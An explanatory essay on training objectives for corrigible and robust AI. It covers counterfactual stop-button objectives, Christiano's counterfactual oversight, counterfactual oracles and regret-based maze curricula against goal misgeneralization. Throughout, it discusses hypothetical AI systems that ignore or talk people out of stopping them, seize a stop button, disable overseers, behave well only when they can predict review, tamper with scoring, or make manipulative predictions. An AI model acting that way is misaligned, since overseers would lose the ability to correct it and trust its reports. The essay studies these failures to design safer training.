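*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that covers this case. In domain randomization, engineers train robots in simulation and randomly vary friction and other properties, hoping that the real world will resemble one of the simulated ones. Suppose there are M equally weighted worlds, and some policy has a regret of at most C in each. Its average regret is then at most C. The policy with the best average score can't have a higher average regret than that, so its regret in the real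 world is at most M·C, or C divided by the real world's weight.

This bound has the same form as the earlier one, but C measures how much a single policy must give up because it doesn't know which world it is in, rather than training error. In the example with two actions, a policy that always takes the first is never more than 0.01 short of the best score, so C is about 0.01. Multiplying this by 1,024 gives about 10, so the bound again allows any regret. If training also misses the best average by ε, the bound becomes (C + ε) / w(c).

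A policy with memory can do better, because it can work out which world it is in and then behave accordingly. For a task of H steps, Chen and colleagues show that the total regret is at most a constant times

D·√(M³·H·log(MH))

where D limits the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The regret per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer. Unfortunately, with 1,024 worlds M³ is about a billion. If the constant is around 1, the guarantee tells us nothing until the task lasts more than a billion steps. The proof also requires that the AI can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Without this condition, the regret can grow in proportion to H. An AI that discovers what people wanted only after it has locked them out for good doesn't satisfy it.

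Chen and colleagues also treat the case of infinitely many worlds, in which the real one may have a probability of exactly zero, by using the combined weight of all worlds close enough to the real one that the policy scores about the same in them. The same idea helps with ten yes-or-no choices. Of the 1,024 courses, 56 differ from the real one in at most two choices, and together they have 5.5 percent of the weight. If the policy's regret were the same in all 56, an ε of 0.01 would limit it to 0.18. With 30 choices, though, only 466 of more than a billion courses are that close, so the bound is useless again.

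### Why failure in the real situation is not just bad luck

If a policy failed in ten courses picked at random from 1,024, the real course would have only about a 1 percent chance of being among them. Some designers might accept that risk. But tailcalled argues that the real course is especially likely to be one of the failures because people in it react to the AI.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, the designer secretly picks a food and makes people say, at random times and for random reasons, that they want it. The AI scores well if people get that food, so it learns to treat what they say as evidence about the secret choice. In real use, people object to a food just after the AI suggests it. One objection could be a coincidence, but after many, the AI could reasonably conclude that people are reacting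 to its suggestions. What they say is then no longer evidence about a secret choice, so the AI has no reason to act on it.

tailcalled originally expected training to prevent this. Since people in training never react to the AI, it would learn to make an exception for remarks about food, even if it knew that people react to things in general. tailcalled still thinks this might work in some cases, but now argues that the exception will be only as strong as the objective requires. In training, remarks sometimes follow suggestions by pure chance. Suppose this happens one time in ten. Five such remarks in a row then have a probability of one in 100,000, so a policy that ignores people after the fifth loses almost nothing in training. In real use, it might start ignoring them within an hour.

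tailcalled concludes that the situations an objective scores should share the statistical properties of the one that actually happens. It isn't enough for the real situation to be as likely in training as any other single situation, which was how tailcalled had first defended the proposal. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time shows why. The most likely sequence of 30 tosses is 30 heads, although it occurs only once in about 4.5 million attempts. Someone who estimates the coin's bias from 30 tosses will usually do reasonably well, but after 30 heads they will conclude that the coin never lands tails.

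tailcalled thinks that the stop button itself mostly escapes this problem. When people turn against the AI, it shuts down quickly, before it has seen much evidence that they are reacting to it. An AI that plans a meetup has to keep responding to people, so the evidence accumulates.

### Bringing imagined wishes closer to real ones

tailcalled considered scoring the AI on its worst case instead of its average, but expected the worst cases to be too extreme to be useful. Another option was to make the imagined wishes more realistic. Real people react at particular moments, however, and the AI influences those moments. A designer who reproduced this would give the AI back some control over what people want, which tailcalled called an "absolute no-go".

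*Conditional plus counterfactual corrigibility* is tailcalled's attempt to get realistic situations anyway. It keeps B_s and V_f, but evaluates them separately under two conditions. S means that people really do come to want to press the button, and F means that they don't. For either condition C,

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C]

U = Control(S) + Control(F)

The vertical bar restricts the average to cases where C holds. On a day when people already want to stop the AI, setting that wish by intervention changes very little, so the first term of Control(S) stays close to reality. The same is true of the second term of Control(F). Within each condition, situations also count in proportion to how often they really occur. If the real course makes up a fifth of the days in F, it gets about a twentieth of the total weight through V_f alone, up from a thousandth.

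The proposal gives up some of the protection against manipulation. The AI can't change which wishes count under B_s + V_f, but its behaviour affects which days belong to S and which to F under the new objective. For this reason, tailcalled suspected that some of the original criticisms might apply again, but couldn't immediately construct a case.

In a made-up case, the AI's work scores 1 on good days and 0.2 on bad days, and half of all days are good. People want to stop it on a tenth of the good days and a tenth of the bad days. V_f then averages 0.6 under both S and F, for a total of 1.2. If the AI then talks people out of wanting to stop it on bad days, only good days remain in S, so the average there rises to 1, while the average in F falls only to 0.58. The total rises to 1.58, although the AI's work is no better. With the original objective it would gain nothing, because V_f would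 average 0.6 over all days whatever people wanted.

tailcalled's own example is an AI that seizes the button and openly starts mass-producing paperclips. Under condition S, people would soon want to stop it, so their reaction would show the AI whether to shut down or carry on, as in Soares's example of the AI that frightens people. tailcalled thought that condition F might discourage this plan. Nobody would tolerate such an AI unless something extraordinary had happened, such as a black hole swallowing the Earth, and the AI would score badly in that case. But tailcalled didn't think this was a sane way for an AI to reason, and wanted a more principled solution. tailcalled also expected strange results wherever events are chaotic.

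A comment on *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* outlines a different approach. The designer first runs the current policy to see how people react. The designer then makes two altered versions of their behaviour, one in which they try to stop the AI and one in which they never do. Training improves the policy against both versions while holding them fixed. If x is the behaviour that training adjusts and y is the policy that people reacted to, the objective is

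u(x, y) = B_s(y)(x) + V_f(y)(x)

where s(y) and f(y) are the two altered versions. The method is *myopic*, meaning that the AI gets no credit for effects that work through people's reactions. The reactions are fairly realistic, but they change whenever the policy does, so an apparent improvement can make things worse. Training may also go round in circles. For example, an AI that always asks permission might make people so relaxed that asking seems pointless. If it stops asking, people start to object, and asking becomes worthwhile again.

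To make the method better behaved, the comment suggests maximizing

u*(π) = u(π, π) − max over p of u(p, π)

This is the policy's negative regret, measured against the reactions the policy itself produces. It is never above 0, and it equals 0 when no other behaviour would do better against those reactions. However, this version adjusts both x and y, so it is no longer properly myopic. An AI could reduce its regret by provoking reactions that leave every possible behaviour with the same low score.

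tailcalled describes no experiment with either proposal. Even the original design may not be precise enough to test, since one commenter on *Stop button* said that he did not understand it well enough to build it in a simple toy world.

### Setting the weights by hand

A designer could instead give more weight to situations that seem important, as B_s + V_f already does for attempts to press the button. But the weights have to add up to 1. If ε is 0.01, a situation needs a weight of at least 0.1 for the bound to limit its regret to 0.1, so at most ten situations can have that guarantee. The designer would need to know roughly what is going to happen in order to choose the right ten.

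It is easier to set weights for broad classes of situations. One proposal reserves a fixed share, a, for cases in which somebody presses the button and divides the rest according to probability:

a·(average score if somebody presses the button) + (1 − a)·(average score weighted by probability)

The second part keeps most of the weight on likely situations. The first part gives the AI a reason to prepare for a button press even if it wrongly becomes certain that nobody will press the button. Probabilities alone would give it no reason to prepare in that case. The drawback is that the AI always prepares slightly too much for a press, even when it correctly expects none.

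The weights still shrink with a reserved share, because the designer has to divide that share among all the things people might be doing when the button is pressed. If a is 0.1 and there are 1,024 possibilities, each gets a weight of about 0.0001.

Designers can also attach weights to goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference to humans, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above the AI's task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that the AI can't make up for a loss on a more important goal with gains on a less important one. A large gap can partly compensate for a situation's rarity. If failing to defer lowers the score by 1,000 times what the whole task is worth, then failing to defer in a course with a weight of 0.001 lowers it about as much as doing no work. But the gap has to grow as fast as the number of courses.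 A large gap also doesn't help if the AI can't tell apart courses that require different ways of deferring. In the example with two actions, multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the second action ahead.

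## Training on a random sample of real use

Giving weight to situations that never happen leaves less weight for those that do. Some researchers would therefore train only on situations that happen, weighting each by how often it occurs. If the average regret after training is ε, the average regret in use is also ε, although the policy may still fail badly in rare situations.

The main argument for training on a random sample of real use is that a failure that never occurs harms no one. A delivery robot that would drive into a crater on the Moon is no worse at delivering parcels in Leeds. Designers also cannot require good behaviour in every conceivable situation, because for any rule a system learns from a finite set of examples, there is a conceivable world in which the examples are the same but the rule fails everywhere else.

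Designers can also retrain a policy as its use changes. Suppose that new kinds of cases replace 1 percent of the familiar ones each week. After a year without retraining, about 41 percent of cases would be unfamiliar. If the designers retrained the policy every week on recent cases, only about 1 percent would be unfamiliar at any time.

On this view, even training an AI not to block access to its stop button doesn't require asking what overseers would want in hypothetical situations. If the AI locks the door to the button in advance, it does so during ordinary use, when an overseer could notice and object. If it would lock the door only on seeing someone reach for the button, it does no harm until someone reaches. Once people do, those occasions are part of real use and can appear in the sample, though they may not appear soon enough.

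### Judging cases after the system has acted

Paul Christiano developed a version of this approach called *counterfactual oversight*. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The coin might land heads once in 100,000 tosses. If it lands heads, a human reviews the case and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if the coin landed heads.

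With random sampling, a person can spend hours reviewing a decision that the machine made in seconds, and could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents the same idea as a way of training:

1. A case arises in real use and the system acts.
2. A random draw then decides whether overseers will judge the case.
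3. If they judge it, their judgement becomes a training example.
4. The system goes on learning from these examples while it operates.

Let x be everything the system observes, a the action it takes, and q the chance that the draw picks a case. Because the draw doesn't depend on x or a,

P(x, a | judged) = q·P(x, a) / q = P(x, a)

When overseers judge a random sample of real use, every combination of observation and action is, on average, as common among judged cases as among all cases. If the system misbehaves 2 percent of the time, it misbehaves in 2 percent of judged cases on average. This is true even of a policy that would behave well only in judged cases if it could identify them, because it can't predict which cases will be drawn. If overseers judge 1,000 random cases and find no fault, they can be 95 percent confident that the current policy's fault rate is below about 0.3 percent.

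The judged cases also include people's real reactions to the system. The meetup AI that stopped listening after too many suspicious coincidences would encounter the same coincidences in training. However, training on a sample of real use loses the protection against manipulation that tailcalled's imposed wishes provide, so overseers can discourage manipulation only by recognising it and disapproving of it.

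The guarantee depends on the system being unable to predict which cases will be sampled. If overseers judged cases only on Mondays, the system could learn to behave well only on Mondays. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to prevent this. He treats the strict procedure as a benchmark and expects less demanding ones to work in most cases.

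The overseers must also be available and competent. If they can't recognise a fault, they will approve it whenever it appears in the sample, and their mistake will carry into the training data. The guarantee that judged cases resemble unjudged ones holds only within the same period. Next month's cases may differ from last month's, so overseers have to judge cases often if they want the system to adapt quickly.

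### The improbable "if" in ordinary training

Engineers usually train a system first and use it afterwards. In Arbital's *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano argues that this practice implicitly defines the right behaviour as whatever the overseer would have done or approved of "if this situation had appeared in training". He finds this unsatisfying because the situation may have had almost no chance of appearing.

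Christiano gives the example of a system that receives an observation labelled 29 November, although the position of the sun shows that it is 30 November. The system has to predict how a human would have labelled the observation on the 29th. It could predict what a person would say if shown a scene from the next day, ignore the sun, or decide that it has misunderstood the weather. Training doesn't settle which of these is right. Christiano uses dates for convenience, but he is more concerned about changes that AI systems cause, including changes in the people who operate them.

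If a coin lands heads only once in 100,000 tosses, heads is improbable, but nothing the system observes is evidence against it, and the system would learn nothing else about the world from seeing heads. It only has to make an ordinary conditional prediction. By contrast, if the system sees a newspaper printed after training ended, it can be sure that this situation did not appear in training.

Counterfactual oversight avoids the improbable "if", but overseers have to stay on hand. Christiano's alternative is to synthesize training data that resemble the coming day's real cases. People train the system each morning and leave it to operate for the rest of the day. The scheme has four learned parts:

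- The *actor* predicts what action a human would recommend.
- The *distinguisher* estimates whether an observation comes from training or from real use.
- The *synthesizer* invents observations for the morning's training, and scores well if the distinguisher takes them for real use.
- The *censor* hides parts of each real observation until the distinguisher gives at least a 1 percent chance that it came from training. It tries to hide as little as possible.

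The synthesized observations count as training data, so the distinguisher learns to detect unconvincing ones and the synthesizer has to make them more realistic. Without the synthesizer and the censor, the system could stop and warn its users whenever the distinguisher assigned a probability above 99 percent to an observation being from real use, but it would then reject any observation that included a calendar.

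The distinguisher gives training and real use equal weight overall, so if its estimates are accurate, an observation that passes the 1 percent threshold is at most 99 times as common in real use as in training. An average regret of ε in training can therefore become at most 99ε in use. For ε = 0.001 this is about 0.1, so the threshold guarantees little unless the average regret in training is very small.

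The censor helps when the synthesizer faces an impossible task. Christiano imagines that the pope publishes a message every morning with the date and a cryptographic signature. The synthesizer can't forge the next signature, but if the censor hides it, the synthesizer can adapt an old message. A more flexible censor would replace large parts of an observation with a summary, and people would compare versions and judge which kept the most useful information. Christiano calls this part "completely outlandish given existing learning techniques".

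He admits that the whole scheme is not very good and offers it mainly as evidence that there is no fundamental obstacle. The scheme fails if the synthesizer can't anticipate the next day's cases and the censor has to hide information that the task requires.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. If everybody trusts an oracle and it predicts that a company's shares will fall, people may sell the shares and make the prediction come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to give such self-fulfilling answers.

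Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system records it, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. The reward is

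R = I·S(F, o)

where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when the oracle gives the expected value of F. Only erased answers count, so the best answer is E[F | erasure]. The oracle can't influence this value through its answer, because nobody sees the answer when an erasure occurs.

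*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two versions of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world where people don't read the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where they do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) introduces a variant in which erasures occur only in the world the AI uses for planning.

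Wei Dai (2019) relates the original design to Christiano's in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An erasure means that the random draw has selected an episode for training. The oracle learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and keeps learning while in use. Whoever supplies the right answer must do so without any influence from the oracle. Counterfactual oversight is the special case in which the oracle predicts what a human would say. Wei Dai also warns that an oracle built with current methods might behave very badly, possibly in a malign way, while still adjusting to a change.

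When the counterfactual oracle answers, it can't tell whether anyone will read the answer, but what happens afterwards depends on whether someone does. Christiano's overseers judge actions that have had their usual effects, whereas the oracle is scored only on answers that nobody read. If erasures occur 1 percent of the time, people read the other 99 percent of answers, so the oracle's coverage objective gives no weight to the usual situation.

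Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, the company made 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero when nobody read the prediction, but not when people did.

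An oracle designed to be accurate when people read its answer would predict 10.5 for this company, and the company would then make exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy to avoid making its own predictions come true. This tradeoff suits someone who wants to know about a future danger, since a useful warning describes what will happen if nobody acts on it, but it doesn't suit an investor who wants to know the actual profit.

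The design also requires somebody to find out the truth when the oracle's answer is hidden. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, they have to test the treatment even though they can't read the prediction. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

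A reader of Wei Dai's post raised a related problem. If several firms run their own oracles and each makes a separate random draw, an unread answer from one will usually coincide with published answers from the others. The oracles may then learn from each other's influence and make manipulative predictions. With ten oracles and a 1 percent chance of erasure for each, when one oracle's answer is unread, the other nine would all be unread too in only one of every 10¹⁸ episodes. The firms could avoid this by sharing a single draw.

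Alex Turner objected that the system that scores the answers is a physical machine, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, does not optimize for tampering. Wei Dai took this to mean that the danger lies in what the trained oracle pursues. One oracle might try to match the right answer, while another might try to make the scoring machine report a match. They would behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so a judge couldn't tell them apart from a random sample of those episodes.

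### Faults that happen before anyone judges them

Suppose that overseers judge 1 percent of cases and that a fault occurs in one case in 1,000. After 100,000 cases, about 100 faults have happened. The chance that overseers judged at least one of them is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

There is therefore a 37 percent chance that they have not seen a single fault, even though the sample was fair. If the fault were ten times rarer, they would have to wait ten times longer to see one, but just as many faults would happen in the meantime, because that number depends only on the share of cases they judge.

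| Share of cases judged | Average number of faults up to the first judged one | Faults needed for a 95% chance that overseers have judged one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Such delays are often acceptable when faults are small. If each fault costs $5 and each review costs $1, the 100 faults cost $500 and the 1,000 reviews cost $1,000. Reviewing every case would cost $100,000, far more than all the faults.

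The same procedure is much less reassuring if a single fault can't be undone. Suppose the fault permanently disables the overseers. The draw has only a 1 percent chance of picking the first such fault, and by then nobody can use the judgement to correct the system. Even the last row of the table allows one fault, because the judgement comes after the action. Weekly retraining has the same weakness, since the first fault may come before the next session.

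Christiano gives a partial reply in *Human in counterfactual loop*, where he points out that a sophisticated system doesn't have to learn about each fault from a judged example. If it hears someone ask for care with some boxes, it can predict that the person would object to any plan that involves dropping them. A system that understands people well enough might therefore avoid an irreversible fault that nobody has judged. Christiano accepts that a weak system may need to consult people often to predict them well, and that even a strong one can make mistakes.

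Overseers might also catch a disaster in its early stages. Christiano argues that if oversight takes few resources, it is more realistic to review the system's detailed plans, including actions that could exclude people from oversight. If a plan to disable the overseers required 50 separate actions that they would reject, judging a random 1 percent of actions would give them about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. This would help only if they recognised what they saw and responded before the plan was complete.

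Judging more of the dangerous-looking cases would improve those odds, and training could give each one less weight to keep the average representative. Overseers would still miss dangers that look ordinary. To prevent the first irreversible fault, the system has to predict the overseers' disapproval correctly or ask for help before it acts. Christiano also suggests synthesizing rare cases in which the system is likely to go wrong, so that people can correct it before those cases arise. Designers who search for failures in this way are no longer training on a random sample of real use.

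## Training on the situations where the policy does worst

Overseers who sample real use have to wait for a rare fault to happen, and even then they may miss it. A designer with a simulator can instead run a search program that tries the current policy in many situations and records where it does badly. The designer then trains the policy on those situations. As the policy improves, the situations where it does worst change, so the search has to continue throughout training.

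This approach is most attractive when a single failure could do lasting harm, since the designer can find and correct the fault in simulation before the system goes into use. The designer also doesn't have to guess how much weight each rare situation deserves, because the search gives more weight to whatever the policy handles badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that more capable AI systems should be better at finding or inventing such situations, so the method may improve as the danger grows.

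In a 2018 post on techniques for optimizing worst-case performance, Paul Christiano described the aim as building systems that never fail too badly, even if their inputs change or the failure is improbable. He suggested, among other techniques, training an adversary to search for inputs on which the system fails. He worried more about malign failures, in which a system competently does something its designers did not intend, than about benign ones, in which it is merely incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take up this distinction and ask which training objectives rule out goal misgeneralization.

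### Situations that expose a wrong goal

A mouse that always heads for the top-left corner of a maze looks perfectly trained as long as the cheese is there. To find out that it has learned the wrong goal, someone has to put the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call reaching the corner a *proxy goal*, and they classify situations by whether pursuing it can cost the mouse the cheese:

- In a *non-distinguishing* situation, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
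- In a *distinguishing* situation, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score for the true goal, where C is a constant of at least 0.

The second definition requires only "some policy" because a mouse on its way to the corner may run over the cheese by luck. Only training in a distinguishing situation can discourage a mouse from taking the shortest route to the corner.

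Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in use. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and training gets within ε of the best value of its objective.

The first theorem is about an expected-value objective. If α is at most ε, some policy whose average training score is within ε of the best possible pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where its average score for the true goal is more than βC below the best possible.

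Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this by constructing the policy. In every non-distinguishing situation, it does what is best for both the proxy goal and the true goal, so it loses nothing. In every distinguishing situation, it follows the proxy goal in a way that loses more than C. It can't lose more than 1 in any situation, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in use.

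As in the earlier problem, a large regret can go undetected in a situation with a small weight, but here this applies to a whole class of situations. The theorem shows only that a bad policy can pass, not that training will find one, since a learning algorithm may happen to favour going to the cheese over going to the corner.

The second theorem is about minimax expected regret. If a policy comes within ε of the minimum, its average regret in use is at most ε, whatever α and β are. The proof has three steps:

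1. The distribution of situations in use is one of the allowed distributions, so the policy's regret in use can't exceed its largest expected regret.
2. Its largest expected regret is at most ε above the smallest that any policy can achieve.
3. If the policy can tell which situation it is in, some policy acts perfectly in all of them, so the smallest achievable value is 0.

Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best average under every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax optimum. A designer who wants protection against every shift therefore has to aim for the minimax optimum.

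But this also means the second theorem nearly restates the objective. A complete failure in one situation out of 1,000 barely changes the average regret, but it raises the largest regret to 1. Getting within 0.01 of the optimum is therefore much harder under minimax expected regret than under an expected-value objective. The theorem guarantees safety if the designer succeeds at this harder task, but it doesn't provide a method for doing so.

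If the search finds a distribution whose expected regret is within δ of the largest, and the policy is within ε of the best response to that distribution, the regret in use is at most ε + δ. But the designer usually can't measure δ, and it can be close to 1 if the search misses every distinguishing situation.

### When the rare situation is the real one

A policy can fail completely in a rare situation and still score well on an expected-value objective. In the mouse example, the rare situation is the one that reveals the fault, and under counterfactual corrigibility it is the real situation.

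In theory, minimax expected regret addresses both problems, because its bound on regret in a situation doesn't depend on that situation's weight. With 1,024 equally likely courses of events and an ε of 0.01, it limits regret in the real course to 0.01, while the bound on average regret guaranteed nothing about that course.

Minimizing the maximum expected regret also helps when the courses look identical. In the earlier example with two actions, equal weights led the policy to always take the action that fails in the real course. Under this objective, the policy takes the other action about 99 percent of the time, and its regret is just under 0.01 in every course.

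No policy can behave perfectly in every course here, so the bound needs an extra term. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace ε with ε + g, where g is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve minus the lowest regret any policy can achieve in use. In this example g is about 0.01, but it can be much larger. If two situations look alike but require opposite actions, and the right action scores 1 and the wrong one 0, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. The objective then doesn't reward reducing regret below 0.5 in any other situation, even where the policy could act perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) that would keep reducing the other regrets once the largest can't fall further.

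None of this resolves tailcalled's dilemma about people who react to the AI. The bound covers the real situation only if the set of allowed situations includes it, so the search would have to include situations where people react to the AI. In those situations, the AI's score depends on reactions that it can influence, and it may get the best achievable score by manipulating people. Training it to reduce its regret would then teach it to manipulate them.

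### How the training programs choose mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the mazes a neural network trains on, keeping everything else, including the learning algorithm, the same.

Domain randomization generates a fresh batch of mazes from a fixed distribution in every round and trains the network on all of them, without searching for hard ones. If one in 100,000 mazes is a distinguishing maze and each batch contains 256 mazes, a distinguishing maze appears about once every 390 batches. A typical run of 200 million steps would include about 16 of them among more than 1.5 million mazes.

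*Robust prioritized level replay*, or PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 mazes, each with an estimate of the policy's regret. It alternates at random between two kinds of round:

- In about two rounds out of three, it generates new mazes, lets the current policy play them and estimates its regret in each. The policy doesn't learn from these games. The program keeps the mazes with the highest estimates and discards others to make room.
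- In the remaining rounds, it draws mazes from the store, mostly those with high regret, trains the policy on them and updates the estimates.

Once a distinguishing maze turns up, PLR⊥ can therefore keep replaying it until the policy handles it well. But it can only replay mazes that the generator has already produced.

*Adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels*, or ACCEL, adds a third kind of round. After training on mazes from the store, it makes 12 random changes to each one, estimates the policy's regret in the altered copies and stores those with high estimates. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse or, in one grid world, the keys and chests. They couldn't turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one, although a single maze with the cheese in the middle could still produce many others like it.

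Both regret-based programs need an estimate of how well the policy could have done. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two. The *max-latest* estimator uses the program's own records:

estimated regret = highest score ever reached in this maze − current policy's average score in it

The *oracle-latest* estimator replaces the first term with the true best score, which a separate program calculates. A reward loses 0.1 percent of its value with every step the mouse takes after the first. If the shortest route to the cheese is 20 steps long, the best possible score is therefore 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there scores 0, so its regret is about 0.98. But if the mouse has never reached the cheese in that maze, the max-latest estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the mouse has nothing to learn there.

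### Three grid worlds

Each maze is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, with walls placed at random.

| Grid world | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese placed at random | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish | About 1% |
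| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse scores only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is nearly always sensible when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests. The classification is only approximate in this environment, because the best route depends on the exact layout.

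Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, also tried 0 and 100 percent, and measured the average score on 256 distinguishing mazes. Below the shares in the table, domain randomization produced mice that scored poorly on those mazes. These mice were still competent, since they did well in ordinary mazes and efficiently pursued the corner, the dish or the keys in the distinguishing ones.

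The regret-based programs usually worked with much smaller shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best. It produced robust mice in all three worlds at every positive share tested, including one maze in 100,000. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimator was the least robust of the regret-based combinations overall.

The makeup of the training mazes supports the theory's explanation. The regret-based programs selected distinguishing mazes far more often than the underlying generator produced them, with one exception in Keys and Chests. As α fell, the programs found fewer of these mazes to select, and each program except ACCEL with exact regret reached a value of α below which its mice pursued the wrong goal.

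Regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomization because the policy also has to play mazes it doesn't learn from, but the extra time alone doesn't explain the difference in results. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran domain randomization for up to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1 percent, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based programs did within 200 million steps.

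A designer can't assume that the table's percentages hold elsewhere. The mouse in Cheese on a Dish perceives the maze as a stack of grids, and the main experiments marked the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in only one grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Marking the dish in more grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based programs. They also report that Langosco and colleagues (2022) prevented goal misgeneralization in a modified version of the video game CoinRun with a share of 2 percent, but didn't try smaller shares. The number of distinguishing situations a policy needs depends on how conspicuous the proxy is, which a designer can't measure without having noticed the proxy.

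The experiments also show why the search should select for high regret rather than low scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the regret-based programs to select the mazes with the lowest scores, the stores filled up with mazes in which walls blocked the mouse from the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, these made up about 80 percent of the store for most training distributions, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary generated mazes. The mice learned almost nothing and did badly even in ordinary mazes. When the cheese is unreachable, every policy has a score of 0 and a regret of 0, so a program that selects for high regret soon discards the maze.

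These results are good evidence that the method can prevent goal misgeneralization in small worlds, but they fall short of the second theorem's guarantee, because the theorem is about the largest regret and the main test measured average scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to every free square of one maze, some mice with good averages still failed on some squares.

### When the best possible score is unknown

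The exception was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. Searching for mazes where the policy did badly therefore gave the mice less useful training than random mazes would have.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimator, which subtracts the mouse's average score from its highest recorded score. In a maze with few chests, the mouse rarely achieves a high score by chance, so its highest recorded score stays well below what is possible. Suppose the mouse could open all three chests in such a maze, but opens one on average and has never opened more. Ignoring points lost to delay, its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0. In an ordinary maze with three keys, it opens 2.5 chests on average and has once opened three, so the estimate is 0.5. The program therefore stores the ordinary maze and drops the one with few chests,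 even though training on that one would have corrected the mouse.

ACCEL then compounds the error by editing the mazes it has wrongly chosen, which produces more mazes like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is why ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage and why PLR⊥ was less affected. With exact regret, ACCEL worked well in the same world.

This failure is a serious problem for the method because goal misgeneralization itself can make regret look small. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal never obtains the reward that the right behaviour would have earned, so that reward is missing from the estimate. The exact calculation avoids this only because the worlds are simple. For each Keys and Chests maze, the separate program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. There is no comparable calculation for an AI that manages a warehouse or talks to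 people.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that regret is approximated because computing it exactly requires the best policy, which training is meant to find. It describes two common substitutes, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo. It then adopts *learnability*, which favours situations that the policy solves sometimes but not reliably.

Learnability makes sense for teaching a skill, because a learner gains little from tasks that it always or never solves. It could fail against goal misgeneralization in the same way as the max-latest estimate. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a maze whose cheese is elsewhere, so the maze gets a low priority even though the mouse's regret there is nearly maximal. Learnability would help only if the mouse sometimes reached the cheese, perhaps early in training before its habit became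 fixed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied learnability as a protection against goal misgeneralization.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging situations, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new measure, called maximised negative advantage, and a generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds each environment. In their experiments, the new measure outperformed existing ones, and combining it with the generator worked best, especially in larger environments. Their work addresses the weakness that undermined ACCEL, although they aimed to improve performance in new environments generally, not to correct wrong goals in particular.

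Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest training a separate network to score as high as it can, so that the program can compare the policy's score with a better benchmark than the policy's own record. This would help as long as the second network doesn't learn the same wrong goal. If both mice go to the corner, their scores are the same and the program again estimates the regret as 0.

### When the score is wrong or misses what matters

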